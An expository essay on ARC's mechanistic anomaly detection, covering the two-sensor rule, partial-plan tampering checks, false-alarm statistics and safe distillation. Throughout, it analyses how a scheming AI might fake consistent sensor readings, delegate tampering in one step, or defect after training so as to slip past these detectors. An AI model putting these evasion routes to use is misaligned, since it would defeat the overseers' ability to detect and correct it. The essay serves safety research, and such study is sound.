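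ARC has limited confidence in the whole method. It isn't clear what it means for an explanation to account for a correlation on a single example. ARC thinks it can make sense of this for cumulant propagation but doesn't know whether it can for other kinds of argument. Christiano had mostly set the two-sensor idea aside until such details were settled. Xu's main worry was that "for the normal reason, for any reason" might make no sense at all.

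### An intention behind both readings

Filan found a common cause in the lever example, where there seems to be none. If the AI is very good at getting what it wants, and it wants both sensors to report a diamond, then both readings follow from that one intention rather than from separate accidents, just as the normal readings follow from one diamond.

Xu again answers by demanding more detailed mechanisms, since an explanation has to describe what the AI does to the camera and to the scale. On the trusted set, a sub-explanation can assume that such interference never affects both sensors at once, but this assumption fails badly on the new input. Xu wasn't sure he had put this accurately and called the area confusing.

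His answer looks right for an AI that never tampered on the trusted set, because under the rule a common cause is a problem only if its link to both readings mattered in training. The intention to fake the readings explained none of the sensors' agreement on the trusted set, so a sub-explanation can keep the intention's effect on each sensor and leave out its joint effect on both.

The case is less clear if the AI always aimed at good readings and, on the trusted set, got them by protecting the diamond. "The AI wanted both sensors to report a diamond, and it gets what it wants" would then explain both the trusted agreement and the tampering. This does no harm if the explanation also contains a more detailed account, in which the sensors agree because the diamond is there. The rule selects the least favourable sub-explanation, so it can use the detailed account and leave out the broad one.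 But if the search for an explanation found only the broad account, the tampering would not be flagged. Xu's demand for detail is therefore a condition on the method that finds explanations, and nobody has shown that a method would meet it.

Xu also asked how the overseers can know that their trusted set contains no tampering if the AI is always trying to make the readings look good. He suggested starting with a policy network whose weights are random, since it cannot plan a deception. The overseers would then check whether a more capable policy produces good readings for the same reason as the random one, though Xu considered this complicated.

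In the comments on the Alignment Research Center post, Vikrant Varma suggested an AI whose deceptive reasoning helps determine its outputs on the trusted set, perhaps because it has read ARC's post about anomaly detection. Christiano's reply resembled his treatment of the paperclip predictor. He argued that the AI always decides to tell the truth on trusted inputs, so a sub-explanation can replace that decision with a constant. That sub-explanation does not account for what the AI says when it later lies about the diamond.

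Under the two-sensor rule, the sub-explanation also has to account for each reading on the new input, so it has to include the decision to lie. We can then flag the lie only if the sub-explanation can leave out the link from that decision to both readings at once, which depends on how the AI constructs the lie.

### A fake with the right look and weight

The Alignment Research Center post proposes a small test world with a diamond on a pressure plate, two cameras pointed at it, and rocks of various colours and weights that a robot can push. The robot could tamper by pushing diamond-coloured rocks in front of the cameras and a rock of the right weight onto the plate. Several objects would then produce the readings that one object used to produce, and the rule should flag the tampering for the same reason it flags levers 4 and 5.

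A single fake with both the right colour and the right weight is much harder to detect, because it causes both readings, just as the diamond does. If we explain the sensors' agreement in the trusted data only by "an object of this colour and weight is on the plate", the same explanation holds for the fake, and the theft goes undetected.

ARC's post on gliders addresses this by tracing the explanation back one more step, using a strawberry as its example. A strawberry's shape, colour, seeds and flavour go together, and an explanation should account for this. Normally they go together because the fruit grew on a strawberry plant, but in a laboratory imitation somebody matched them one by one. If convincing imitations are rare enough in training, an argument can explain 99.9999% of the correlation without including them, so an imitation doesn't count as a strawberry. The same reasoning should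 catch the fake diamond, whose maker had to match its look and weight to the original.

ARC applies this strictly. An atom-for-atom copy of a strawberry doesn't count, and neither does a berry from a plant grown from a synthesised copy of a strawberry's genome. Christiano first thought that excluding the atomic copy was a flaw, but came to think it was correct. If he asked an AI to move him somewhere, he wouldn't want it to kill him and put a perfect copy there.

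Going back further can also exclude honest actions, as with the diamond that the conservator puts back. If a robot smashes a strawberry on the way and then carefully rebuilds it, the strawberry fails the test, although ARC says the verdict should ideally depend on whether the smashed berry would have counted. A strawberry picked by a robot should pass, but only if the method can separate why the berry's properties occur together from why it reached the plate.

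Look and weight can't distinguish the owner's diamond from another real diamond of the same cut, either. The substitute's look and weight agree for the usual reason, so the rule applied to these two sensors would probably let the swap through. Christiano and colleagues discussed a chair that somebody replaces with an identical one between 7:05 and 7:06, and insisted that it would be plainly wrong to say the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. This suggests using readings from different times as the two sensors. Today's picture should match yesterday's because the diamond lay undisturbed or somebody defended it, not because a thief swapped in a good match. The glider example already uses readings from different times, since B fires 100 steps after A.

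### Tampering where the signals meet

So far the camera and the scale have had separate connections to the owner, but real sensors often share equipment. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (2026) simulates an installation with 15 instruments and an attacker who can break into a gateway that relays signals from several of them. In 70% of its simulated attacks, the attacker alters two or more sensors on one gateway. Christiano and colleagues also put this possibility first in their list of ways the normal chain from people to pictures can break. They note that the data in the record may not be coming from the camera at all.

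Suppose both of the vault's signals normally pass through a recorder, and a thief breaks into it. The result of the two-sensor rule then depends on how the recorder works.

If the camera and scale signals are stored separately, the thief has to overwrite both records. A single break-in does this, but its link to both records played no part in making the sensors agree in the trusted cases. A sub-explanation can include the break-in's effect on each record while leaving out its joint effect on both, so the detector flags the plan.

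Now suppose the recorder combines the two signals into a single stored value, "diamond" or "no diamond", and sends it to both of the owner's screens. On the trusted set the value is "diamond" half the time, so its variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which is also the covariance of the two screens. Every permitted sub-explanation has to include the link from the stored value to both screens. If the thief sets the value to "diamond", a sub-explanation also has to include that act, because nothing else explains what either screen shows. The screens' agreement then follows from the sub-explanation, so the theft passes. Setting the value plays the same role in this explanation as building the wall did in the lever example.

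The rule picks out the latest common cause, as ARC intended, but here that is the recorder's memory, not the diamond. The overseers could avoid this by explaining forecasts of the two signals before they reach the recorder. In general, they need sensors whose signals stay separate between the diamond and the reading.

They also need this to be true inside the predictor. The scheming predictor from Christiano's paperclip example could lie by modeling a vault in which the diamond is still on its pedestal, then computing the picture and the weight from that model. If it used the same part of the network that it uses for honest forecasts, the last common cause of its two outputs would be the diamond in the modeled scene. That was also their last common cause on the trusted set, where the modeled scene was always the one the predictor actually expected, so the rule would pass the lie. The rule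 would catch a cruder lie, in which the predictor made up the picture and the weight separately. Christiano's reply to Varma covers the crude lie well, but it's hard to see how it covers the consistent one once the rule requires each reading to have an explanation.

### Better sensors and a sixth camera

Filan imagined two people who serve as sensors, watching camera feeds to check that everyone is flourishing. A beneficial AI could keep them from falling ill, help them concentrate, or get them to talk to each other more. These changes would make them more accurate, but might also change how closely their reports agree. He worried that the detector would flag harmless improvements, and that almost anything good an AI does might improve some sensor.

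Xu wasn't sure of the answer. Under the two-sensor rule, it seems to depend on whether the improvement adds a new way to produce a reading. If the AI wipes a smudge off the lens, the picture still comes from the diamond through the lens, so there is nothing new to explain. If the AI replaces the lens with a radar, the camera's reading depends on a link that was absent from the trusted set, and a sub-explanation could leave out the radar's part in the agreement. The detector might then flag a legitimate upgrade.

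If one of the talkative watchers sees that all is well and tells the other, their reports agree because they talked, and the rule would probably flag this. When the report is true, the flag is a false alarm, but a reasonable one, because anyone who deceives the first watcher now deceives both.

Xu's fallback is to leave sensor design to people and have the AI only protect them from outside threats. The AI could still supply things that people can point to the way they point to the diamond. For example, people who had strawberries or iron in front of them during training can ask for more of either, on the condition that it is there for the normal reason. Xu doubted that they could ask for a better camera this way, though somebody very clever might find a method, and he wasn't convinced that being unable to would be a serious loss.

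Slow changes are easier to handle. If people can still verify after each change that everyone is alive, they can collect new trusted examples and redefine good outcomes in terms of the new sensors. Upgrading every camera at once is dangerous because people might then no longer know how any of them works.

In Xu's example, an AI's overseers add a sixth camera to its original five. The explanation refers only to those five, so by default the AI ignores the sixth when it chooses its actions. To include the sixth, the overseers need a new trusted set on which all six cameras show people who really are alive. Filan suggested keeping some sensors unchanged at every stage, and Xu thought the overseers could use the first five cameras to label examples for the sixth. Xu expected this to work but had not thought it through, and he mostly considered it outside the scope of his research.

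If somebody fools all five cameras while the overseers are collecting the new examples, the tampered examples will be mislabelled "good" and added to the trusted set. If this happens often enough to exceed ε, a sub-explanation can no longer leave the tampering out, and the detector will accept the same tampering from then on.

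## Checking whether half-finished tampering gives contradictory readings

The two-sensor rule compares each new plan with the trusted set. David Matolcsi describes another proposal, which replaces this comparison with a check of what would happen if someone carried out only part of the plan. A half-finished defence may fail, but every camera will then show that the diamond is gone, whereas half-finished tampering may leave one camera showing a diamond and another showing an empty pedestal. Matolcsi presents this as ARC's way of distinguishing sensor tampering from benign distribution shift, and thinks it developed from the two-sensor rule.

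To apply the test, the overseers remove some of a plan's actions and ask the predictor what the sensors would show. If any version of the plan leads to readings that contradict each other, they treat the full plan as tampering. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) describes the same intuition and credits ARC with inspiring it.

### Two plans for two cameras

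Suppose an AI is guarding a diamond in a vault with two cameras, A and B, and a robber is on his way. One plan is for the AI to shut a steel door and bolt it, which keeps the robber out only if it does both. The other is for the AI to let him take the diamond and to hang a photograph of it in front of each camera. Each plan has two actions that the AI can take or skip, so each has four versions.

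| Plan | Actions carried out | Camera A | Camera B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Shut the door and bolt it | diamond | diamond |
| Honest | Only shut the door | empty | empty |
| Honest | Only slide the bolt | empty | empty |
| Honest | Neither | empty | empty |
| Tampering | Cover A and B | diamond | diamond |
| Tampering | Only cover A | diamond | empty |
| Tampering | Only cover B | empty | diamond |
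| Tampering | Neither | empty | empty |

The two complete plans lead to the same forecast, but carrying out only half of the tampering plan always makes the camera readings contradict each other, while carrying out only half of the honest plan never does.

A defence can pass this check whether or not anyone has used it before. Nothing in the trusted set resembles the AI's defence in Matolcsi's nanobot battle, but it passes because the two cameras would still agree if only half of it were carried out. Removing half of the AI's swarm might let the robber's nanobots escape with the diamond, but both cameras would then show an empty pedestal.

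A single video can also reveal tampering, because it has enough detail for a bad forgery to contradict itself. Roger and colleagues point out that an AI might hack both cameras but still give itself away by producing footage that looks fake.

However, this check only works if the sensors agree when an honest plan fails. In another setting that Roger and colleagues study, the measurements are test cases for a computer program. A program that should add two numbers but instead doubles the first will pass a test with 1 and 1 and a test with 2 and 2, but fail a test with 1 and 2. This disagreement comes from an ordinary bug, so it is poor evidence of tampering.

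### Removing part of a plan

If the AI wrote its plans in English, the overseers could delete some of the sentences, but Matolcsi assumes the plans will be in an internal code that people can't read. He expects cruder deletions would still work to some extent, and thinks adding noise to the AI's activations, sometimes called "getting the AI drunk", might too. He thinks such experiments are promising, but he doesn't see how they relate to ARC's work on explanations. As far as he knew, nobody at ARC had worked out how explanations would provide a more principled way to make deletions.

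Even if the overseers can read the plan, the result can depend on which actions they remove. Matolcsi writes that deleting half of an honest plan's actions will never make the cameras contradict each other. This seems too strong for plans that involve the cameras. Suppose the AI turns camera A to the wall so that a cleaner can reach the lens, and then turns it back. If the overseers delete the second action, camera A shows a bare wall while camera B shows the diamond, so the test flags routine maintenance.

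The overseers could instead remove parts of the explanation for why the plan works, but Matolcsi never understood how they would do this. An honest defence works partly because gravity is constant, and he has no idea whether deleting that fact would make the forecast contradictory. If deleting it means forecasting a world without gravity, a camera could still show a diamond while a scale shows no weight, and the test would flag an honest plan. If deleting it means making no assumption about gravity, as when someone leaves a link out of a heuristic argument, it is unclear what the forecast should be.

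One possible reply is to limit what the overseers may remove. Under the two-sensor rule in the Alignment Research Center post, a sub-explanation must still account for nearly all of the sensors' agreement on the trusted set. Gravity contributes to that agreement every night, so it would have to stay. But this limit again requires the comparison with the trusted set that the new test was supposed to avoid. Matolcsi says that he may have misunderstood the proposal, and that a version based on explanations may make more sense than the one he describes.

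### Too many versions to check

A plan with n actions has 2ⁿ versions, counting the complete plan and the empty one. Twenty actions give about a million versions, and fifty give about 10¹⁵, which would take 36 years to check at a million forecasts per second. Matolcsi raises this objection but isn't very worried about it, because he expects some efficient search to work.

A simple calculation supports him. Suppose the robber gets the diamond in every version of a tampering plan, and no action helps to fool both cameras. The overseers remove each action at random with the same probability. Camera A always shows a diamond if that probability is 0 and never does if it is 1, so at some probability in between, it shows a diamond in half of the forecasts. At that probability, camera A has an even chance of contradicting camera B, whatever camera B shows and however many actions the plan has. The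 chance that the cameras agree in all of ten random versions is therefore only 1 in 1,024.

Random sampling also makes the test less sensitive to the predictor's mistakes. Half-finished plans can be hard to forecast because they can be strange, such as sliding the bolt on an open door. Suppose the predictor wrongly forecasts a contradiction for one version in a thousand, and its mistakes are independent. If the overseers check all 1,024 versions of an honest ten-action plan and flag any contradiction, they have a 1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴, or about 64%, chance of a false alarm. If they instead sample versions and count the contradictions, they should find a rate of about 0.1% for the honest plan and up to 50% for the tampering plan, which are easy to tell apart.

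But the mistakes may not be independent. If the cameras agreed in all of its training data, the predictor may have learned to forecast agreement even when someone has covered only one of them. No amount of sampling would then expose the tampering. Roger and colleagues similarly say that failed tampering must both leave evidence in the real world and lead the predictor to forecast that evidence.

### Tampering in a single step

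The calculation assumed that someone has to fool each camera separately. Suppose the AI's plan is to hire a forger and tell him to make both cameras show a diamond. This plan has only one action. If the AI hires him, both cameras show a diamond, and if it doesn't, both show an empty pedestal. A plan to hire a guard has the same two results, so the test can't distinguish the forger from the guard. Matolcsi raises this problem for an AI that hires people or builds another AI to do the tampering.

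It can also arise without a helper. A thief needs only one action to change what both screens show in the earlier example, where a recorder sends one stored value to both. The Alignment Research Center discusses an extreme case, in which a sensor reading is whatever ends up in a dataset in a data centre. A successful AI rebellion could then erase every trace of itself, however many sensors had recorded it.

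Matolcsi understands that explanations are supposed to help here. The explanation for why both cameras show a diamond includes the facts that the forger will cover camera A and that he will cover camera B. Removing one of these facts produces contradictory readings, which removing the hiring could not do. However, this works only if the explanation describes what the forger does. If it says that he is competent and that his job is to fool the cameras, it contains no separate fact about each camera to remove, and Matolcsi sees this as another case of the trouble with explanations by purpose.

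The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has answered a similar objection to a related idea, making sensors so robust that an AI could tamper with them only deliberately. The objection is that building another agent to do the tampering is always a simple action. ARC replies that the other agent must still tamper deliberately, which might be detectable, and that overseers can watch closely for signs of delegation. It also thinks researchers should get a method working without outside agents before giving it up because of them. That is sensible advice for research, but if the vault's owner searches for plans that pass the test, the search will still favour tampering that takes a single step.

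### Guarding the cameras

An honest plan can also produce contradictions if the robber is the one who tampers. Suppose he means to steal the diamond and hang a photograph of it in front of each camera. The AI plans to lock the door, guard camera A and guard camera B. This plan has eight versions. In the four where the AI locks the door, both cameras show a diamond, whether they show the real one or a photograph. In the other four, the robber gets the diamond:

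| Cameras guarded, door unlocked | Camera A | Camera B |
|---|---|---|
| Both | empty | empty |
| Only A | empty | diamond (photograph) |
| Only B | diamond (photograph) | empty |
| Neither | diamond (photograph) | diamond (photograph) |

Two of the eight versions are contradictory, so the test flags the plan even though the AI never meant to deceive anyone. Counting contradictions doesn't prevent this false alarm, because a quarter of the versions is far too many to explain as predictor errors. The false alarm is a particular problem because Xu's fallback relies on the AI to protect the sensors from outside threats.

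According to Matolcsi, ARC accepts that this is a weakness and has no solution. Roger and colleagues describe the same limitation, which is that evidence of tampering was just as plausible when an AI had protected the sensors from somebody else as when the tampering succeeded. They say elsewhere that tampering by outsiders isn't relevant in most scenarios, but a thief who tries to hide his theft is not an unusual case for a vault.

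Matolcsi considers the problem somewhat serious. The ARC researcher who listed false alarms among the most serious objections to the wider agenda also said that Christiano still seemed to think ARC could resolve them, but did not say how.

### Learning from failed attempts

Roger and colleagues tested a related idea on language models, using failed tampering already in their data instead of removing parts of plans. One of their datasets consists of short Python programs in which a protector and a robber each act on a vault. Three measurements then check the vault's shine, its hardness, and whether its printed description contains the word "Diamond".

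In one of these programs, the diamond is gone, but a hard rock fakes the hardness and two altered functions fake the other measurements. The partial-removal test would be easy to run here, because the actions are lines of code. If we remove one or two of the three fakes, some measurements indicate a diamond and others don't, so six of the eight possible versions give contradictory readings.

Roger and colleagues first trained a model to predict the measurements. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that works on the model's internal activity, to distinguish programs with contradictory measurements from trusted programs. On programs where all three measurements indicated a diamond, the probe separated real diamonds from fakes with an AUROC of 0.93, although its training included no labelled examples of successful tampering. This suggests that failed and successful tampering produce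 similar internal activity in the model, at least for these programs.

The probe did less well on other datasets. It was the best method on stories about an AI that may deceive an auditor about its profits, but was far from perfect. On the dataset of program tests, where ordinary bugs also cause contradictions, it did no better than the simplest methods. Roger and colleagues were unsure whether the methods or the datasets caused the weaker results, but noted that failed tampering leaves no strong evidence in the program-test dataset.

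Roger and colleagues also didn't train an AI to evade detection. An AI rewarded for good readings would learn to avoid contradictory ones, which would leave few failed attempts to train a probe on. They suggest that people could write examples of partial tampering, which may be feasible even when fooling every sensor at once is too hard. They also suggest training a model to tamper in a safer environment, with weaker penalties for contradictory readings, and collecting its failures.

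## Defining anomalies without the notion of a reason

Overseers might not need to define what makes two reasons the same. They could instead treat every unfamiliar mechanism as suspect and let people decide each case, or compare the model with a slower one they already trust.

### Flagging everything new

In his interview with Filan, Xu divides mechanistic anomaly detection into two parts. The in-distribution part is catching a model that very rarely defects on new inputs from the same source as the trusted set. The out-of-distribution part is telling good responses from bad ones in situations that the source never produced.

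Xu's review method suits the in-distribution half. People inspect any mechanism absent from the trusted set and add the harmless ones to a list. Overseers still have to decide how finely to divide the mechanisms, but the division no longer has to separate harmless novelty from betrayal, because people make that judgement afterwards.

Filan wasn't sure what distinguished the two halves, since rare events such as a coup also occur in an unchanging world. Xu replied that the main question is whether the overseers can handle an alarm for every new thing, and conceded that "in-distribution" might be the wrong name. His meteor example shows why, because a source that never changes could still produce a meteor once in ten million inputs, and nobody would want the AI to wait for a reviewer when that happened.

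### Counting the false alarms

Xu's false alarm rate of about 1/n (one in a million for a million trusted samples) assumes that the samples are independent and come from a fixed distribution. The same assumption limits how often the model can defect, because a model that defected much more often than once in n samples would have done so on the trusted set.

Many rare mechanisms can together push the false alarm rate far above 1/n. The Good–Turing estimate, which statisticians use to judge how much a survey of species has missed, estimates the total without requiring us to know how many mechanisms exist or how common each one is. If N₁ is the number of mechanisms that appeared exactly once in the n samples, the chance that the next sample uses an unlisted mechanism is about N₁/n. Xu doesn't mention this estimate, and applying it here extends his argument.

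To see why, suppose that one of the million samples, chosen at random, had arrived last. It would have set off an alarm only if no other sample used its mechanism. If 50,000 mechanisms appeared exactly once, the chance of this is 50,000 in a million, or 5%. The next sample comes from the same source, so it should have about the same chance of setting off an alarm. Xu's figure of one in a million would be correct if only one mechanism had appeared exactly once.

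The alarm rate falls as the list grows, but it may fall slowly. Suppose the number of different mechanisms grows very roughly as the square root of the number of inputs, as the number of different words does with the length of a text. A million samples with 50,000 one-time mechanisms would then contain about 100,000 mechanisms in all. After another billion inputs, the alarm rate would be down to about 0.16%, but reviewers would have inspected about three million harmless cases. A model that defects once in a billion inputs would have defected about once in that time. The detector would have flagged the defection, but a reviewer would still have had to recognise it among the harmless cases.

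A billion trusted samples collected in advance would prevent most of these alarms, but someone would have to make sure that all of them were clean.

### When review comes too late

Review works when the action can wait and a person can tell whether it is harmful. If a model that writes software uses an unlisted mechanism, its overseers can hold back the code for a week and read it. According to the Alignment Research Center post, overseers who catch a model turning against them can shut it down and retrain it on the case in which they caught it. Christiano adds that this may fail when the stakes are high. A temporary shutdown could itself cause a catastrophe, or people may be unable to judge the case even after the detector flags it.

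Xu imagines retraining the model with a negative reward for the defection, but Christiano warns in *Returning to ARC* that models penalised for bad behaviour may keep seeking reward and try harder to avoid the penalty. He also writes that even people who are optimistic about monitoring typically expect reviewers who rely on advice they can't trust to fail at some point to recognise malicious behaviour that somebody shows them, though nobody knows when this will happen.

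Erik Jenner describes a company staffed entirely by AIs, whose owner wants them to make money without breaking the law. A detector compares each favourable audit with audits from periods when the owner was sure that nobody had tried to fool the auditor. If the reasons for the favourable result seem to differ, the auditor investigates more thoroughly than would be practical for every audit. Some activities may be too complicated for even a thorough audit to settle. Jenner suggests that the owner might then have to treat anything suspicious as harmful and train the AIs to avoid it. The auditor would no longer need to reach a verdict, but the AIs would also learn to avoid honest innovations that look suspicious.

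In the Alignment Research Center post, Christiano thinks it may be acceptable to flag and oversee every new situation when the worry is a scheming model. But he considers it absolutely necessary to handle new situations when the task is to find out whether the diamond is really there.

### When the source changes

The Good–Turing estimate works because any trusted sample could have traded places with the next one. Once the world changes, this is no longer true, and the estimate no longer predicts how many alarms to expect. Suppose that while the overseers collected their trusted set, robberies happened on one night in a million, and each needed a defence that nobody had used before. These defences would cause one alarm per million nights. If a gang moves into the area and attempts a robbery every tenth night, they will cause an alarm every tenth night, and each time the robber may be gone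 before the reviewer has finished checking the alarm.

Distribution shift also removes the limit on defections. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on ARC's research, Hilton (2025) pointed out that rare failures can become much more likely when the distribution shifts. His example is a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Even a trusted set of a trillion clean samples from 2026 would not limit how often this model misbehaves in 2032. A detector that flags every unlisted mechanism should still detect the change, but it will also flag any harmless mechanisms that respond to the new year.

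Xu thought the most likely outcome was that none of this would work, but that if it did, ARC would probably solve both halves rather than only the in-distribution one. Solving the in-distribution half alone might deal with scheming, or some kinds of it, but he expected it to be "not that useful" for finding out what a model knows about the diamond.

### A slower model as the standard

Because it is so confusing what should count as an anomaly, ARC often assumes a setting that Matolcsi describes, called safe distillation. The overseers have a trusted model T, which is slow because it reasons at length before answering. They train a smarter model U to solve the same tasks much faster. Training a fast model to reproduce a slower one's answers is called distillation, and the word "safe" is there because the overseers worry that U is scheming. U might give T's answers throughout training and then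 betray its overseers once it learns that training is over.

For simplicity, Matolcsi assumes that both models answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether a plan is safe to carry out. An input x is anomalous exactly when U(x) ≠ T(x). This definition does not mention reasons or mechanisms. It gives an exact answer for every input, including inputs unlike any in training, and anyone with enough time could find that answer by running T. The year 2024 does not make an input anomalous if both models handle it the same way. If T would approve of deflecting a meteor and reject a rebellion, the definition also distinguishes Xu's two responses to the meteor.

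The detector has to run about as fast as U, since otherwise the overseers could use T. Suppose T takes an hour per question and U takes a second. Checking one answer in 3,600 at random with T would only double the average computing time, but a single betrayal would go unchecked with a probability of 99.97%. The overseers therefore need a way to predict T's answer without running T.

This could be possible because U solves the same problems as T, and the right parts of U may contain T's answer. In practice, U will sometimes make honest mistakes, and a fast detector can't be expected to catch many of them, because U would probably have given T's answer if it were that easy to work out. Matolcsi's requirement allows for this, since the detector only needs a low false alarm rate and a high chance of catching a deliberate betrayal, where U may have worked out T's answer and chosen to give another.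 But if U decides to betray its overseers before it starts on the question, it may never compute the right answer, and then the detector can't find that answer in U.

### Matching two models that think differently

Matolcsi never understood what the overseers were supposed to do with T, beyond using it to define the question. As he recalls, the vague plan was to find parts of U that play the same role as parts of T and use them to predict T's answer. He is very pessimistic about finding such matches.

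Matolcsi's clearest example is chess. Let U be a strong chess-playing network and let T be exhaustive search, which examines every possible continuation of the game. The two will often choose the same move, and the detector should flag cases where U deliberately plays a bad one. But U recognises good positions through learned patterns, and Matolcsi can't imagine matching its activations to parts of an exhaustive search. T also has too many continuations to examine for anyone to finish running it, so the definition of an anomaly would be exact but impossible to check.

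He thinks more realistic cases are about as hopeless. U may produce its answer in a single pass through the network, while T writes out a long chain of thought. The problem is even harder if the models can use tools, search the web or consult people, because part of the explanation for why U and T agree would be what a search engine returns, a fact about the world that nobody can derive from either model's weights.

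ARC researchers have answered related points in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, though their replies don't concern safe distillation itself. Christiano used chess to illustrate ARC's aim of explaining everything that happens inside a computation. He wrote in 2026 that it should be possible to derive from a chess model's workings that losing its queen makes it 96.2% less likely to beat a particular opponent, and that this should be more accurate than playing out a set of games. A network with a trillion parameters would have one explanation of roughly the same size, which ARC hopes to learn during training and then use for many questions.

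If this worked, the overseers could study U's play directly and might not need to match U to T. However, predicting how often a model wins over many games, as in Christiano's example, is easier than recognising one deliberately bad move, and a betrayal may happen in only one game.

He agreed that explanations of models that use tools have to include facts about the environment, such as that a calculator returns accurate results. ARC would learn these facts much as a model does, by training on predictions, and would try to learn roughly the same ones the AI relies on. He admitted that this area had received less attention, but he felt fairly good about it. If ARC failed, he expected it to fail even on models that work in a closed setting like a Python interpreter. Another ARC researcher, after discussing this with colleagues, told Matolcsi that he was basically right and that no realistic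 application could avoid such facts, if only because real models learn from real data.

These replies make the tool problem seem less hopeless, but they don't answer Matolcsi's complaint about T. He suspects that the overseers would still have to detect anomalies from a set of examples, just as they would without a trusted model.

### What each way gives up

The two approaches make different mistakes. The table gives their verdicts on a few cases, assuming that both detectors work perfectly.

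| Case | Review and listing | Comparison with T |
|---|---|---|
| A harmless answer that depends on a new year | flagged until somebody approves it | passes if T gives the same answer |
| A new and honest defence | flagged, perhaps until it is too late | passes if T approves it |
| U correctly approves a plan that T wrongly rejects | passes if the mechanism is on the list | flagged |
| An honest mistake by a familiar mechanism | passes | flagged |
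| A betrayal by a new mechanism | flagged | flagged |
| A betrayal by a mechanism that reviewers wrongly listed as harmless | passes | flagged |

Overseers who rely on review can't respond quickly to new situations. With a trusted model T, they can let U act quickly, even faster than T, but they can't use any judgement better than T's. A defence too clever for T to understand would set off a false alarm, just as it might under the definitions based on reasons.

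They also need T. In the vault, a slow model that judged plans by the forecast video would approve convincing tampering, and a fast model that agreed with it would pass. T would have to determine whether the diamond was really there, which is what the owner wanted to find out. In his essay for the Alignment Research Center, Winer lists a well-defined function for scoring outcomes, even a slow and impractical one, among the ingredients ARC's plan requires. He considers it the most neglected part of the agenda.

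ARC's *Competing with sampling* starts from a more general kind of slow judge, a catastrophe detector C, which returns 1 if a model's output is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. C could be a group of AI models that investigates the output at length. Safe distillation is the special case in which only one answer is safe and C runs T to find it. ARC accepts that a model smarter than C could learn to fool it. ARC plans to make C so robust that only a deliberate effort could fool it, and then to explain why C usually returns 0 in training. A second detector, A, would return 1 whenever C returned 0 for an unusual reason. ARC would train the model to keep the average of max{C, A} low, so an output would count as bad if either detector returned 1. But building A would require a definition of "the same reason", which a slow judge had seemed to make unnecessary.

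## Whether two mechanisms can always be told apart

Even if researchers agreed on what makes two reasons different, overseers would still need a distinguisher, an efficient algorithm that identifies which of two mechanisms produced a given output. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of its input length.

In the simplest case, a circuit outputs 1 if A(x) or B(x) is true, and we can find out why by computing A(x) and B(x) separately. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) contains a slightly less obvious circuit, which takes three positive integers a, b and c and accepts if max(a, b) = max(b, c). When it accepts, it is usually because b is at least as large as a and c, as in (4, 9, 2), but it also accepts (7, 3, 7) because a = c. If the numbers are random and at most 1,000, the first reason applies about a third of the time and the second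 about once in a thousand. The circuit never compares a with c directly, but anyone who knows the two reasons can make that comparison in one step.

A determinant can be 0 for different reasons. For a matrix with rows (p, q) and (r, s), the determinant is ps − qr. With rows (2, 0) and (4, 0), it is 0 because both products contain a zero. With rows (2, 3) and (4, 6), it is 0 because both products are 12 and cancel. The determinant of a 20 × 20 matrix combines about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products, and the usual methods calculate it without listing them, so a result of 0 doesn't tell us which case we are in. But we can replace every non-zero entry with a random number and calculate again. The matrix with rows (2, 0) and (4, 0) will still give 0, while the one with rows (2, 3) and (4, 6) might become (5, 1) and (2, 7), which gives 33.

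### Christiano's conjecture

In his 2022 post for the Alignment Research Center, Christiano conjectures that whenever two clearly distinct mechanisms can each make a function output 1, some efficient algorithm can identify which of them did so for a given input. The vault's owner only needs to detect tampering, but ARC stated the conjecture for all clearly distinct mechanisms and planned to look for special features of tampering only if the general claim failed. ARC also expected the distinction to matter more as thieves improve, because plans that fake the diamond's safety would eventually outnumber plans that protect it, and a planner that searches for good-looking forecasts would mostly find fakes.

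Christiano guessed there was perhaps a 20% chance that some formal version of the conjecture is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. A version with a very demanding notion of "clearly distinct" might be true but not cover tampering. Even the strong version would ensure only that there is a difference between two mechanisms that can be found. It would not tell us which unfamiliar mechanisms are honest defences.

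It would be odd for a hidden structure to affect what a circuit does while remaining undetectable, and Christiano knew of no counterexample to the conjecture. But he gave these points little weight. A claim about all circuits would have consequences for number theory, dynamical systems and neural networks, and he had never seen anything like it. The determinant and the primality tests below also weaken the intuition, since each shows that a structure is present without making it explicit. Until "distinct mechanisms" is defined precisely, counterexamples are hard to search for, and it is tempting to redraw the categories when one turns up.

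Whether two mechanisms can always be told apart depends on what counts as a mechanism, as a standard problem in cryptography shows. Let N be the product of two large secret primes, and consider only numbers x that share no factor with N. Let a function output 1 if x is a square modulo both primes or modulo neither. For N = 15, it outputs 1 on 1 and 4, which are squares modulo both 3 and 5, and on 2 and 8, which are squares modulo neither. Anyone can compute this function from x and N using the Jacobi symbol, but nobody knows an efficient way to tell the two cases apart without the primes. If the two cases are different mechanisms, this is a likely counterexample to the conjecture. A defender of the conjecture could reply that they are not, because the calculation never determines which case holds, and the function outputs 1 exactly half the time, which leaves no regularity to explain.

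### Primes and Carmichael numbers

Christiano's hard case has a regularity to explain. The Fermat test checks whether a number n is prime without looking for its factors. We pick a number a smaller than n, compute aⁿ, and pass n if the remainder after dividing by n is a. In symbols, the condition is aⁿ ≡ a (mod n). For n = 7 and a = 2, 2⁷ = 128 = 18 · 7 + 2, so 7 passes. For n = 9 and a = 2, 2⁹ = 512 = 56 · 9 + 8, so 9 fails. Repeated squaring keeps the calculation short even when n has hundreds of digits.

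Every prime passes for every a. A few composite numbers pass for some values of a, such as 341 = 11 · 31, which passes with 2, but a second try with 3 exposes it. Carmichael numbers are composites that pass for every a. The smallest is 561 = 3 · 11 · 17, and it passes for the following reason:

1. If p is prime and does not divide a, then a^(p−1) ≡ 1 (mod p). This is Fermat's little theorem.
2. For the three prime factors of 561, p − 1 is 2, 10 and 16. Each of these divides 560.
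3. So a⁵⁶⁰ ≡ 1 modulo each factor that does not divide a, and multiplying by a gives a⁵⁶¹ ≡ a. If the factor does divide a, both sides are 0.
4. The difference a⁵⁶¹ − a is therefore a multiple of 3, of 11 and of 17, and so of 561.

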